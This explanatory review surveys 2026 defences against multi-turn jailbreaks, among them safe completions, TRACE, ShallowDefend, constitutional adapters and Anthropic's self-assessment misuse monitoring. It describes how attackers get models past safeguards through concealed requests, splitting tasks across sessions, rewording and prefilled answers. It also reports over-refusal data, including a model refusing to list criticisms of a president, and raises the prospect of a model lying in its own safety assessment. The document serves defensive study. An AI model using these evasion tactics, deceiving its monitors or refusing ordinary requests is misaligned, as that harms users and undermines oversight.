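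OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour, which now depends on whether the answer would make wrongdoing materially easier rather than on whether the user is asking for advice or instructions for wrongdoing. Obvious intent still matters, so the model should refuse even a general question from a user who announces a plan to hurt people.

This removes much of an honest user's need to explain. They get the general answer at once, because it would be acceptable even if they were lying. For the same reason, an attacker should gain less from a false story. But people with a legitimate need for the detail, such as licensed technicians, may not get it however well they explain.

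### OpenAI's results and an outside test

Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in the safety method. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use. The safe-completion version gave safer answers to dual-use prompts and about equally safe answers to the others. Its safe answers to malicious prompts scored over one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. A bare refusal scores 1 on this scale and safety advice scores 2, so much of the gain could come from better refusals.

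Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, then compared the two versions' answers to 2,000 prompts. They rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained version's. They found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

The researchers also compared GPT-5 Thinking with the older, refusal-trained o3. GPT-5's answers were safe more often, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. Its unsafe answers were also less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, graders put 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers in the two most harmful categories, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in much more than safety training, so the smaller gains in the controlled experiment are better evidence for the method.

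OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a test built from realistic conversations with many turns, though the test did not single out concealed requests. GPT-5's faster version, gpt-5-main, did significantly better than GPT-4o on requests for help with violent and non-violent wrongdoing, which OpenAI credits to safe completions. It did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation, although OpenAI describes the sexual exploitation failures as low in severity.

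An outside test in July 2026 was less favourable to limited answers. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 115 tasks, written in harmless, dual-use and malicious versions. When a model answered a dual-use prompt in general terms but stayed on the risky topic, the judge rated the answer unsafe 58% of the time, compared with 52% for direct, unrestricted answers. The figure fell to 19% when the model first turned the request into a safer task and then helped with that in detail.

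Models may have chosen general answers for the riskier prompts, which would make those answers look worse than they are. The judge also disagreed most with human raters on dual-use prompts. Still, leaving out the steps evidently does not make an answer safe, because an overview can reveal which weak points to look for. In the invoice example, the safer reply would explain how to design better checks rather than summarize the frauds.

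Small changes in wording also affected whether answers were safe. Uppaal and colleagues tested five wordings of each dual-use prompt. On average, all five answers were safe for 53% of the prompts, all five were unsafe for 21%, and the result depended on the wording for the remaining 25%. An attacker who can rephrase a request several times would benefit from this.

### Safe answers that add up to harm

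The most serious objection to safe completions predates the method. In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) argued that individually acceptable answers can together give someone dangerous knowledge, and proved that any defence that limits this must also make the model less useful.

The reward h × s scores a single answer, so it doesn't account for what the user has already collected. In the invoice-fraud dialogue, each of the early replies might deserve a safety score near 1, although together they supply most of what the fraud requires. A training method like MTSA can count that harm because it scores a reply by how the conversation ends. But it has to predict what the user will do next, which brings back the guessing about intent that safe completions were meant to avoid.

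How much the objection matters depends on the harm. Someone who pieces together a fraud email from general advice has probably saved little effort compared with a web search. For biological weapons, where specialised knowledge may be the main obstacle, even a partial answer could help an attacker a lot.

OpenAI has since trained ChatGPT to use warning signs from earlier in a conversation and, in rare, serious cases, short safety notes from previous conversations. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published in May, acknowledges that some requests cause concern only in combination with earlier ones. In tests with long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI gives no starting rates, so it is unclear how many failures remain. It also reports that users had no meaningful preference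 between ordinary chats with and without the notes, which is some evidence that the notes do little harm to everyday use. The work so far covers only self-harm and harm to others, but OpenAI says it may extend similar methods to biology and cybersecurity.

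## Autumn 2026: training methods that weigh safety against refusals

OpenAI could build safe completions into its own main model, but most academic researchers work with smaller open models. In September and October 2026, three teams published new defences for these smaller models. All three also tested their defended models on harmless prompts, which many earlier teams had not done, so their results show whether the defences made the models refuse more harmless requests.

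### TRACE: training on 400 single messages

The October 2026 method *TRACE* (unrelated to the two earlier defences of that name) trains a model on 400 single-message harmful requests, each paired with a safe answer and a harmful one. The researchers argue that very different attack conversations can end in similar harmful answers, so a model that has learned not to write those answers might resist attack conversations it has never seen.

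The safe answers are short refusals with a median length of 14 words. The training data contains no harmless questions, so, as with Red Queen Guard, it includes no penalty for refusing too much.

The method first decides which parts of a refusal matter most. Ordinary fine-tuning gives every token the same weight, but in "I cannot help", the word "cannot" does most of the refusing. TRACE finds such tokens with a public copy of the original model from which someone has removed the direction in the weights that produces refusals. For each token of the safe answer it computes:

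r_j = log π₀(y_j | c_j) − log π_a(y_j | c_j)

Here y_j is the token, and c_j is the request plus the answer so far. π₀ is the token's probability under the original model, and π_a is its probability under the copy that no longer refuses. A high r_j means the token is much more likely under the original model than under the copy, so it is probably part of refusing.

The opening word matters too, because a model that begins with "Sure" will usually go on to comply. TRACE therefore gives each token some credit for the refusal that follows it:

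G_j = r_j + λ G_{j+1}

The number λ, set to 0.5, controls the weight given to later tokens. Suppose the three words of "I cannot help" have r values of 0.6, 1.0 and 0.2. Calculated from the last word back, G is 0.2 for "help", 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.1 for "cannot", and 0.6 + 0.5 × 1.1 = 1.15 for "I". "I" ranks highest, although "cannot" has more refusal evidence of its own.

The researchers rescale these values within each answer and turn them into weights w_j that average 1. The loss for a safe answer is:

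L_safe = − Σ w_j log π(y_j | c_j)

where π is the model in training. The higher a token's weight, the harder training pushes the model to write it.

### Suppressing the harmful answer

Much of a harmful answer is ordinary text that a model should still be able to write, so TRACE acts on at most ten positions in each one. It picks the positions where the probability of the next token has risen most in the model being trained, relative to the original model. This is only a rough guide, since a large rise does not mean that the token is harmful.

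Suppressing one token can leave its synonyms untouched. Suppose the next word of a harmful answer is "send", and the model gives "send" a probability of 0.4, "email" 0.3 and "forward" 0.1. If training lowered only "send", the model could write "email" instead. TRACE builds a target s_j that mixes the observed word with the model's own likely choices, half and half:

s_j = 0.5 × (all weight on the observed word) + 0.5 × (the model's probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1 over the likely words)

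With these three words, the target gives 0.75 to "send", 0.19 to "email" and 0.06 to "forward". The loss is:

L_harm = −log σ(0.5 C − 1)

C is close to the average cross-entropy between the targets and the model's predictions. As the model gives the target words less probability overall, C rises and the loss falls.

However, the formula does not always suppress the synonyms. The researchers' derivation shows that a training step lowers an alternative word's raw score only if the group holds less than half the model's probability. In this example the group holds 0.8, so the step lowers the score of "send" and raises the scores of "email" and "forward", though by less than if the target had contained "send" alone. Language models often put most of their probability on a few words, so such increases are probably common.

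### A gradient penalty in place of harmless examples

Most earlier defences protect a model's general ability by mixing ordinary examples into the training data. TRACE adds a penalty instead:

L = L_safe + L_harm + λ_r ‖∇(L_safe + L_harm)‖

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, which gives the direction in which changing the weights raises the loss fastest. The double bars show the gradient's length, which is how steeply the loss rises in that direction. In the simplest form of training, a shorter gradient means a smaller change to the model at each step, and so less disturbance to its other behaviour.

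Computing the penalty exactly would take a lot of computation, so the researchers approximate it. At each step, they compute the gradient at the current weights, move the weights a distance ξ along it, and compute the gradient again. They then restore the weights and update them with a mix of 10% of the first gradient and 90% of the second. The extra calculation raises training time for Llama-3.1-8B from about 2.1 to 3.0 hours on one chip.

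The argument about small steps doesn't directly apply to the actual training, which uses the AdamW optimizer. AdamW rescales each update, so a shorter gradient doesn't necessarily produce a smaller change. The researchers acknowledge this limit and rely on experiments to show the effect on the model's ability.

### What the risk bound requires

*TRACE* also proves that training on single messages can limit harm in whole conversations, if several conditions hold:

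R ≤ [ 1 − ρ (1 − e^(2ε − Δ)) ] B + L

The symbols have these meanings:

- R is the expected number of harmful replies in a conversation with the trained model.
- B adds up the probability that the original model would give to unsafe tokens at each point in that same conversation.
- ρ is the share of B at points that resemble a training example with the same harmful aim.
- Δ measures how strongly training suppressed unsafe tokens in those examples.
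- ε measures how much the probability of unsafe tokens can differ between an example and the matching point in a conversation.
- L is any increase in unsafe probability at points that match no example.

Some of the dangerous cases must resemble the training examples, and the suppression must be strong enough to carry over from a single message to a conversation (Δ must exceed 2ε). Training must also not make the model much more dangerous elsewhere.

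Suppose B is 2, ρ is 0.6, Δ is 3, ε is 0.5 and L is 0.1. Then e^(−2) is about 0.135, the bracket is about 0.48, and R is at most 1.06. This is much lower than 2, but it doesn't usefully limit the attack success rate, which can't exceed 100% anyway. If ε were 1.5, the bracket would be 1 and the training wouldn't guarantee any reduction.

Concealed requests are a hard case for this theorem because they can make ε large. In the Red Queen experiments, GPT-4o refused nearly all direct requests but answered most concealed ones with the same aim. The difference may be smaller once a model is partway through a harmful answer, but the researchers did not estimate ρ or ε for any model. B also describes the original model's behaviour in the trained model's conversations rather than its own, so the theorem does not prove that training makes a model safer. The theorem identifies what has to be true for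 single-message training to work, and the evidence that such training does work comes from attack tests.

### TRACE on Llama-3.1-8B

The researchers ran seven multi-turn attacks. Two of them, *SafeDialBench* and MHJ, replay fixed messages. MHJ is a set of 537 conversations from the 2024 study by Li, Han and colleagues, in which people attacked defended models. In the other five attacks, a language model adapts its messages to the replies. An attack counted as successful if any reply in the conversation was harmful. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent. DPO was trained on the same 400 examples.

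| Attack | Undefended | DPO | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack | 58.2 | 54.8 | 22.1 |
| Crescendo | 56.0 | 64.7 | 31.3 |
| MHJ | 68.0 | 62.0 | 22.8 |
| SafeDialBench | 43.4 | 42.2 | 17.6 |
| STAR | 61.3 | 60.7 | 43.3 |
| RACE | 40.4 | 35.6 | 18.9 |
| X-Teaming | 91.8 | 92.5 | 34.0 |
| Mean | 59.9 | 58.9 | 27.1 |

The model trained with DPO learned almost nothing useful about conversations from these examples, while TRACE more than halved the mean attack success rate. The MMLU score fell from 67.8 to 66.7, and the score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a passage, fell from 79.1 to 78.3.

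Most of the gain came from the weighting of safe answers, which cut DPO's mean ASR from 58.9% to 41.3% when added to it. Refusal evidence helped only when a token's score included evidence from later tokens. When the researchers scored each token only by its own refusal evidence (λ = 0), the mean ASR was 43.6%, no better than the 42.1% they got without refusal evidence. Removing the suppression of harmful tokens weakened the defence less, raising the mean from 27.1% to 34.9%.

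The researchers chose their settings on the same tests that they report for Llama-3.1-8B, which probably makes that result look better than it is. But similar settings also lowered the mean attack success rate on two models they had not tuned for, from 62.3% to 26.6% on Gemma-3-1B and from 56.4% to 27.3% on Qwen-3.5-9B, although X-Teaming still succeeded 76.7% of the time on the Qwen model. On Qwen-3.6-27B, where the researchers trained only a small addition to the weights, the mean fell less, from 47.1% to 34.4%.

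Some of the other figures are unreliable. The paper gives the same seven attack rates, to the second decimal, for undefended Qwen-3.5-27B and undefended Llama-3.1-8B, so TRACE's effect on Qwen-3.5-27B is unknown. Three older defences have identical MHJ results on Gemma-3-1B and Qwen-3.5-9B. In the experiment that varied the number of suppressed positions, the rates for STAR and RACE match exactly in three of the seven rows. These look like copying mistakes, and they weaken the comparisons with older methods more than the main Llama result.

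### How refusals rise as the ASR falls

The undefended Llama model refused 5.5% of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, and the TRACE model refused 17.2%. The researchers then varied ξ, the distance used in the gradient penalty, and trained a new model for each value.

| Version | Mean ASR | XSTest refusals | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 59.9% | 5.5% | 67.8 | 79.1 |
| ξ = 0.01 | 31.3% | 12.2% | 67.6 | 79.0 |
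| ξ = 0.05 (default) | 27.1% | 17.2% | 66.7 | 78.3 |
| ξ = 0.1 | 25.6% | 22.9% | 66.5 | 78.0 |
| ξ = 0.2 | 23.6% | 47.5% | 66.2 | 77.8 |

Setting ξ to 0.01, the smallest value, lowered the attack success rate by 28.6 points compared with no defence and raised refusals by 6.7 points. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered the attack success rate by only 2 more points and added nearly 25 points of refusals. For a general chatbot, 0.01 looks like a better choice than the researchers' default.

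The ability scores again reflected little of the increase in refusals. Between the smallest and largest ξ, MMLU fell by 1.5 points while refusals almost quadrupled. Neither MMLU nor HellaSwag gives the model a chance to refuse.

The sweep also raises doubts about how the penalty works. In the formula, a larger ξ strengthens the penalty, which should protect ability better. Removing the penalty hurt ability most, cutting HellaSwag to 75.4. But among the versions with a penalty, a larger ξ went with lower scores and more refusals, so in practice ξ works as a setting for caution.

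W-DOOR, an older method that weights each token by its own evidence, refused 11.8% of the XSTest prompts and had a mean ASR of 59.3%. At ξ = 0.01, TRACE refused about as many prompts and had roughly half the ASR, so its protection did not come simply from refusing more. However, the researchers measured refusals only on Llama and only on XSTest. The reported percentages also don't correspond to whole numbers of prompts, even averaged over five runs, so it is unclear how they counted refusals.

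One conversation in the paper shows over-refusal after several turns. The user asked for common criticisms of political leaders, which the model listed, and then asked which ones people most often level at the current president. The model refused and described criticism of political leaders as illegal or harmful. The conversation was one of the attack tests, so the refusal counted in the defence's favour. Attack sets that include such mild requests reward some of the caution that XSTest penalises.

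### ShallowDefend: deciding before answering

Safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer, so researchers call it shallow. If an attacker steers the conversation so that an agreeable opening seems natural, the model tends to continue without refusing. *ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turns this weakness into a defence by controlling the answer's first words.

The model is instructed to begin every reply with a line about what the user really wants and whether helping could cause real harm. The next line gives a decision to comply or refuse, and the answer follows. In the last turn of the invoice-fraud dialogue, the model might write that the user wants to deceive a particular accounts clerk, then a decision to refuse, and then the refusal itself.

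The instruction alone helps a little, and the team then used reinforcement learning to improve the decisions. Half of the training conversations were attacks of five kinds, and half were ordinary chats from UltraChat. The researchers therefore knew in advance which decision was right for each conversation, and a simple rule could set the reward:

R = 1 if the final decision is correct and an answer follows it; otherwise R = 0

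The second condition stops the model from writing "refuse" and then nothing. Unlike most earlier methods, this method doesn't use a judge model during training, so the trained model can't learn a judge's mistakes.

For each conversation, the model makes 16 attempts. Suppose the conversation is an attack and 12 attempts end in a decision to refuse. The average reward is 0.75, and training makes the 12 correct attempts more likely and the other four less likely. If all 16 attempts ended in the same decision, the model would learn nothing from that conversation. The reward depends only on the last turn, where the attack is supposed to succeed. When the researchers spread the reward over every turn, the model became less safe.

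A second version uses a classifier to judge the answer itself and allows a third decision, to redirect the user to something safe.

The rule doesn't depend on the answer, so a model could decide to refuse and then help anyway. Ma and colleagues tested for this on 104 attacks by replacing the model's decision. When they inserted "refuse", even the untrained model gave a safe answer every time. When they inserted "comply", the untrained model mostly gave unsafe answers, but the trained model was much safer. Training had therefore changed the answers as well as the decisions. Leaving out the decision line during training removed most of the protection, and the resulting model did worse than the undefended model against human-written attacks.

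The rule could lead a model to refuse honest users. Half the training data rewards helpfulness, but these harmless conversations, which match the attacks in length and form, are general chat and seldom concern crime or weapons. A model could therefore earn nearly full reward by refusing whenever such a subject comes up, without learning to tell a fraudster's request from an auditor's.

### Earlier methods trained on the same data

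Earlier comparisons usually did not separate the effect of a training method from the effect of its data. Ma and colleagues trained models with DPO, MTSA, MUSE-D and X-Boundary on the same conversations they used for their own defence. They then replayed five sets of attacks and had GPT-5-mini judge the final answers.

In the table, "safe" is the average share of attacks that the model answered safely, and the MHJ column gives the share for human-written attacks alone. The ability score is an average over six tests, and MT-Bench scores are out of 10. "Prompt only" means the model was given the instruction but not the training.

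| Model | Defence | Safe | Safe, MHJ | Ability | XSTest refusals | XSB refusals | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 59.9% | 38.0% | 66.3 | 10.0% | 30.0% | 6.20 |
| | DPO | 69.4% | 46.7% | 66.4 | 10.4% | 34.4% | 6.26 |
| | MTSA | 69.2% | 47.1% | 66.4 | 10.8% | 36.5% | 6.12 |
| | MUSE-D | 67.2% | 45.3% | 66.4 | 8.4% | 33.2% | 6.27 |
| | X-Boundary | 86.3% | 52.0% | 66.0 | 16.8% | 50.3% | 6.26 |
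| | prompt only | 66.3% | 44.3% | 66.3 | 8.0% | 33.8% | 5.61 |
| | ShallowDefend, rule | 90.4% | 58.5% | 66.8 | 20.4% | 54.4% | 5.86 |
| | ShallowDefend, classifier | 92.9% | 71.1% | 65.8 | 21.6% | 50.0% | 5.21 |
| Qwen3-8B | none | 46.1% | 22.3% | 65.0 | 7.2% | 15.6% | 6.08 |
| | DPO | 80.2% | 53.6% | 64.2 | 26.0% | 39.4% | 5.87 |
| | MTSA | 84.8% | 70.9% | 64.2 | 38.4% | 53.5% | 5.99 |
| | MUSE-D | 85.7% | 61.5% | 64.4 | 20.4% | 40.9% | 5.87 |
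| | X-Boundary | 64.6% | 27.4% | 65.1 | 18.8% | 49.1% | 5.69 |
| | prompt only | 71.8% | 46.9% | 65.0 | 14.8% | 37.9% | 7.33 |
| | ShallowDefend, rule | 93.4% | 75.2% | 64.6 | 26.4% | 56.8% | 7.36 |
| | ShallowDefend, classifier | 87.6% | 63.1% | 64.7 | 16.8% | 42.6% | 6.96 |

The rule-rewarded version raised average safety on Llama from 59.9% to 90.4%, but it also doubled refusals on XSTest. On XSB, the model refused 185 of the 340 harmless prompts (54.4%), up from 102 (30.0%). Ma and colleagues call the increase in refusals modest, which is hard to accept when the model refuses more than half of these prompts.

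The other methods also tended to refuse more when they were safer. On Llama, X-Boundary was the safest of the four older methods and refused the most, while DPO, MTSA and MUSE-D changed both measures only slightly. On Qwen, the classifier-rewarded version and MUSE-D had similar safety and refusal rates. The rule-rewarded version was safer than both but refused more harmless prompts. The new method therefore seems to reach higher levels of safety than the old ones, but there is little sign that it refuses fewer harmless prompts at the same level of safety.

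On Llama, the way MTSA and MUSE-D choose which replies to change brought no visible benefit over plain DPO. On Qwen, both were about five points safer than DPO. MTSA did better than MUSE-D on human-written attacks but refused nearly twice as many XSTest prompts.

The Llama comparison may be unfair to DPO, MTSA and MUSE-D. On Qwen, the published settings for all four older methods had almost no effect, so Ma and colleagues changed them. For DPO, they raised the learning rate and trained for eight passes. On Llama, they kept the published settings, and the three methods changed safety and refusals so little that they may have needed more training. Lu and colleagues' earlier DPO experiments on Llama-3-8B produced much larger changes in both.

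X-Boundary's results depended heavily on the training data, as Lu and colleagues had also found. It gave Llama-3.1-8B no overall protection after training on TRACE's 400 single messages, but it was the strongest of the older methods on that model here, where it was trained on multi-turn attacks.

### Human-written attacks and the choice of judge

The rule-rewarded Llama model was weaker against attacks written by people than the averages suggest. It handled only 58.5% of the MHJ conversations safely, giving harmful answers in about 223 of 537. Two of the five kinds of attack in its training data came from the study that produced MHJ, so its training had already covered some of these tactics.

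The attacks were also replayed, so someone attacking this model directly would probably succeed more often.

The share of answers rated safe depends on the judge. GPT-5-mini put it at 58.5%, while five other judges put it between 69.3% and 77.8% for the same answers. All six agreed much more closely on the improvement over the undefended model, which ranged from 17 to 24 points. Readers can therefore be more confident that the defence helps against human-written attacks than about how many of those attacks still succeed.

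### Ability tests that never met the defence

Ma and colleagues report that the defence preserves general ability, with Llama averaging 66.8, compared with 66.3 before. But the six tests behind that average, including MMLU and GSM8K, give the model plain text to complete. They omit the chat format, and therefore the instruction to assess, decide and respond. This is clear from the prompt-only version, which scores exactly the same as the undefended model on every test.

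The tests show that the training left the model's knowledge and mathematical skill mostly intact. They can't show how well the model solves problems in a chat, where it would first assess the user's intent and might then refuse. The claim of preserved ability is therefore untested for most of what the defended system would do in use.

MT-Bench is an exception because it uses the chat format. On Llama, the score fell from 6.20 to 5.86 with the rule reward, which could be chance, and to 5.21 with the classifier reward, which is probably a real loss. On Qwen, the score rose from 6.08 to 7.36, but the instruction alone had raised it to 7.33, so the training did not cause the improvement. A better check would be to run GSM8K and a coding test in the chat format, with the instruction in place, and count refusals separately from wrong answers.

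The defence also relies on the provider controlling the start of each reply. When Ma and colleagues inserted the first words of a harmful answer after a decision to refuse, the protection weakened as they added more words, especially on Qwen. Anyone who has downloaded the model can do this, but an ordinary chatbot user can't.

### Constitutional adapters

In *Constitutional Adapters*, published in September 2026, Lowet and Kurzeja present a method that trains on descriptions of good conduct and uses no attack data. They had first tried to learn a defence from examples of refused requests and successful jailbreaks, but it generalised poorly to new attacks.

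Claude Opus 5 wrote about 18,000 documents based on Anthropic's constitution for Claude, mostly stories in which an AI character acts on its principles, along with conversations in which an assistant gives advice on a difficult choice. It also wrote a control set of similar size based on an invented handbook about careful work, with no ethical content. The researchers trained a small LoRA addition to the model on each set and subtracted one from the other:

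W′ = W + α (ΔW_C − ΔW_K)

W is one of the model's original weight matrices. ΔW_C is the addition learned from the constitution documents, ΔW_K is the addition learned from the control documents, and α sets the strength. Both sets of documents teach the model the style of machine-written documents, and learning that style can itself weaken safety. Subtracting ΔW_K should remove much of this shared effect and leave the ethical content.

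The table shows results for Qwen3.5-4B at the standard strength of 1, calculated from three training runs with different random seeds. The refusal scores count a partial refusal as half a refusal.

| Test | Undefended | With adapter, average | Range over three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo ASR | 99.2% | 75.3% | 64.9–83.4% |
| ActorAttack ASR | 95.0% | 58.8% | 47.2–66.5% |
| XSTest refusals | 5.0% | 24.3% | 12.1–39.6% |
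| OR-Bench hard subset refusals | 76.4% | 84.5% | 81.4–89.2% |
| MMLU | 73.8 | 69.6 | 69.4–69.8 |
| GSM8K | 96.2 | 94.0 | 93.2–95.4 |
| BigCodeBench (coding) | 45.8 | 25.0 | 23.9–27.2 |
| BFCL (use of software tools) | 78.3 | 64.0 | 60.7–70.6 |

The model learned some resistance to these attacks from stories and advice, whereas a system prompt telling it to refuse harmful requests lowered the two attack rates by only 3 and 5 points. The adapter also held up better in long contexts. When the researchers put a long passage from an old book between the system prompt and a single-message attack, the prompt no longer helped, but the adapter still did.

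But most Crescendo attacks still succeeded, and the model lost nearly half of its coding score and almost a fifth of its tool-use score, while GSM8K fell by only about two points. Coding and tool-use tests require the model to produce something that works, so scores can fall because of refusals as well as lost skill. In a related experiment, adapters trained directly on the chat version of the model often refused the coding tasks outright. A version that acts on activations instead of weights lowered the coding score by only about 8 points, but it gave less protection against Crescendo.

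Over-refusal also varied a lot between runs with identical data and settings. The XSTest refusal score was 12.1% in one run and 39.6% in another. The run with the most refusals also gave the best protection against both multi-turn attacks. A developer would have to test each trained adapter before using it, since the data and settings alone do not determine how cautious the model becomes. Lowet and Kurzeja found somewhat smaller and less consistent effects on three other model families.

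The adapter's strength, α, can be changed while the model is in use, without retraining. Between 0.5 and 1.25, higher strengths gave more protection and more refusals. A provider could keep the adapter weak for most users and strengthen it for those who keep trying to get around the rules. The provider would need a reliable way to identify them, because an honest user flagged by mistake would get a model that refuses more and writes worse code.

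## 2026: monitoring for misuse spread across many conversations

A provider must identify persistent attackers before it can treat them differently, and a single conversation may contain too little evidence. Suppose the fraudster in the invoice example uses two accounts and opens a new conversation for each of the five requests. Safety-trained models and session-level guards then process each request as an opening message, without the history that made the later ones suspicious. On its own, a request for help with a supplier's email looks like ordinary office work.

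The security group Cisco Talos studied attackers' own prompt logs and found that they got past safeguards by dividing work between sessions (Mascellino, August 2026, *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks*). In Cisco's separate multi-turn tests, no model was fully resistant (Constantin, July 2026, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*), and attack success rates ranged from 7.9% to 88.3% across 15 closed models (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Those results are a reason to have another layer of defence for when the first ones fail, though they are not evidence about divided tasks.

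Monitoring can be that layer, because the provider can compare many conversations from the same customer.

### How self-assessment works

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, October 2026) described a monitoring method that Anthropic had used since June. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude records whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and gives a one-sentence reason. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), adds that users do not see the assessment and that it is not included in the later conversation.

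The method takes little extra compute because Claude has already processed the conversation. As a language model processes text, it computes values for each token that it reuses when processing later tokens. The server keeps these values in memory, in the key-value (KV) cache, so that the model does not have to reprocess the earlier text before generating each new token, and the cache is still available when the reply ends.

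Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a conversation has 8,000 tokens and the safety rules have 2,000. A separate guard has to process all 10,000 before giving a verdict. Self-assessment might process a 40-token instruction and write a 30-token answer. Processing those 70 tokens still uses the stored values for the whole conversation, but it takes far less computation. 凤凰网 reports that self-assessment adds under 2% to computation on real traffic. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers added 23.7%.

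The same report says Anthropic trained Claude for this task in two stages. First, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, read the full safety rules and wrote example assessments for Claude to imitate. Claude learned only from the assessments, not from the conversations before them, so it did not learn to write the users' harmful messages. Second, reinforcement learning rewarded correct formatting, detection and classification, and priority scores close to the stronger model's.

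### What the detection rates are measured against

Self-assessment by Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, flagged 78% of potentially harmful conversations and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Zhang and colleagues measured these rates against the verdicts of a stronger model prompted to act as a classifier, so the 78% is the share of that classifier's flags that Claude reproduced. The share of all harmful conversations that Claude caught could differ.

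Suppose 1,000 conversations are harmful and the stronger classifier flags 800 of them. If Claude matched 78% of those flags, it would catch 624. If it caught none of the other 200, its true detection rate would be about 62%. Well-concealed requests would probably be overrepresented among those 200, because the classifier is also most likely to miss them. The comparison can also understate Claude's accuracy, because a harmful conversation that Claude flags and the classifier misses counts as a false positive.

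Mythos Preview's role as teacher adds to the uncertainty, because Claude can inherit its blind spots. If Mythos Preview also supplied the reference verdicts, the test would not reveal them. However, Zhang and colleagues offer some evidence from outside the test, reporting that self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

凤凰网 describes two further experiments that suggest the method depends on general understanding. Across four models of different sizes, detection at a 1% false-positive rate rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest. In the other experiment, Anthropic removed all examples of either cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data. Detection of the missing type hardly fell, and for fraud it stayed above 80%. This result is encouraging because many of the retrained models in earlier studies did best against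 the attacks that had supplied their training data.

### A million conversations

As with DeepContext, a low false-positive rate can still produce mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. For illustration, if 1,000 of a million conversations were harmful, and the 78% and 1% rates held for truly harmful and harmless conversations, the monitor would correctly flag 780 conversations and raise 9,990 false alarms.

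| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 780 | 9,990 | 10,770 |
| Not flagged | 220 | 989,010 | 989,230 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 7% of the flags are correct. If each flag ended the conversation, the provider would cut off nearly 13 honest users for every dishonest one. If a reviewer checks the flag and clears it instead, the honest user loses only some privacy. But at five minutes per flag, the 10,770 flags would take about 900 hours to review, so the provider has to start with the flags that have the highest priority scores.

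The result depends heavily on the assumed share of harmful conversations. If 1 in 100 were harmful, there would be 7,800 correct flags and 9,900 false ones, so about 44% of flags would be correct. Flags are therefore more reliable for accounts that already look suspicious.

Repeated flags can also reveal a harmful task split across conversations. If a customer holds 200 harmless conversations in a day and the false-positive rate is 1%, one would expect two flags. If all 200 were instead fragments of a harmful project, each with a 5% chance of being flagged, one would expect ten, even though most fragments would pass unnoticed. If false alarms were independent, only about one honest customer in 25,000 would reach ten flags. In practice they are not, because a hospital or security company will set off the same false alarm repeatedly, so a reviewer still has to find out what the customer does.

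In outline, Anthropic's system groups each day's flags by organisation and passes accounts with several high-priority flags to the safety team, 凤凰网 reports. In one investigation, the team found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer, and Anthropic sent evidence to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September, the team followed the flags to a group using Claude's coding tool to run romance and investment scams.

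Self-assessment did much worse when used to block attacks immediately, lowering the attack success rate only from 79% to 54% in Anthropic's test. An attacker who sees a block learns which message caused it and can try another wording. Silent flags don't reveal this, though if the provider suspends the account, the attacker can still open a new one and change tactics.

### When the misled model is also the assessor

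O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that a model that has just accepted a false story must then judge that story. A small separate guard model may understand less, but the attacker has not spent ten messages persuading it to cooperate. If Claude accepted that a worried neighbour needed a criminal's plan for comparison, its assessment may repeat that innocent explanation.

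The objection is strongest for concealed requests. Claude's assessment covers both the conversations in which it refused and those in which it helped. The refused ones should be much easier to flag, because Claude has already recognised the problem, so a high overall detection rate could hide a low rate among successful attacks. Reporting the two groups separately would show how serious this problem is.

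The assessment may well catch some of the model's own mistakes, because Claude can now see its finished answer and is asked about safety instead of being asked for help. Husieva and Alvarez's experiments on smaller models also suggested that activations can contain information about harm without producing a refusal, and a direct question might bring that information out. The misuse that only self-assessment found is consistent with this view, but it can't be used to estimate how much went unnoticed.

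A model that deceives its users could also lie when assessing itself. This matters because Anthropic also uses the method to catch Claude exceeding its instructions. O'Shei expects companies to combine self-assessment with outside controls that the model cannot bypass by argument. An independent guard is worth the extra computation here if it makes different mistakes from the model.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

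Comparing conversations requires storing them. Many companies in regulated industries had arranged for zero data retention, under which Anthropic discarded prompts and replies after checking them. In June 2026 Anthropic ended this for its most capable models and began storing conversations with them for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that espionage and extortion campaigns may be visible only across many requests. By default no employee can read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers can open it in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

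Many customers found this hard to accept. Banks, hospitals and law firms hold information that only certain people may see. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced an alternative, designed with more than 100 customers, and the public beta opened in November. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) works as follows:

1. The customer stores its conversations in its own cloud account and can encrypt them with its own keys.
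2. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for serious misuse, such as work on cyber or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen credentials.
3. When they find a worrying pattern, they create a report called a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or replies.
4. The customer's security staff collect the report and investigate.

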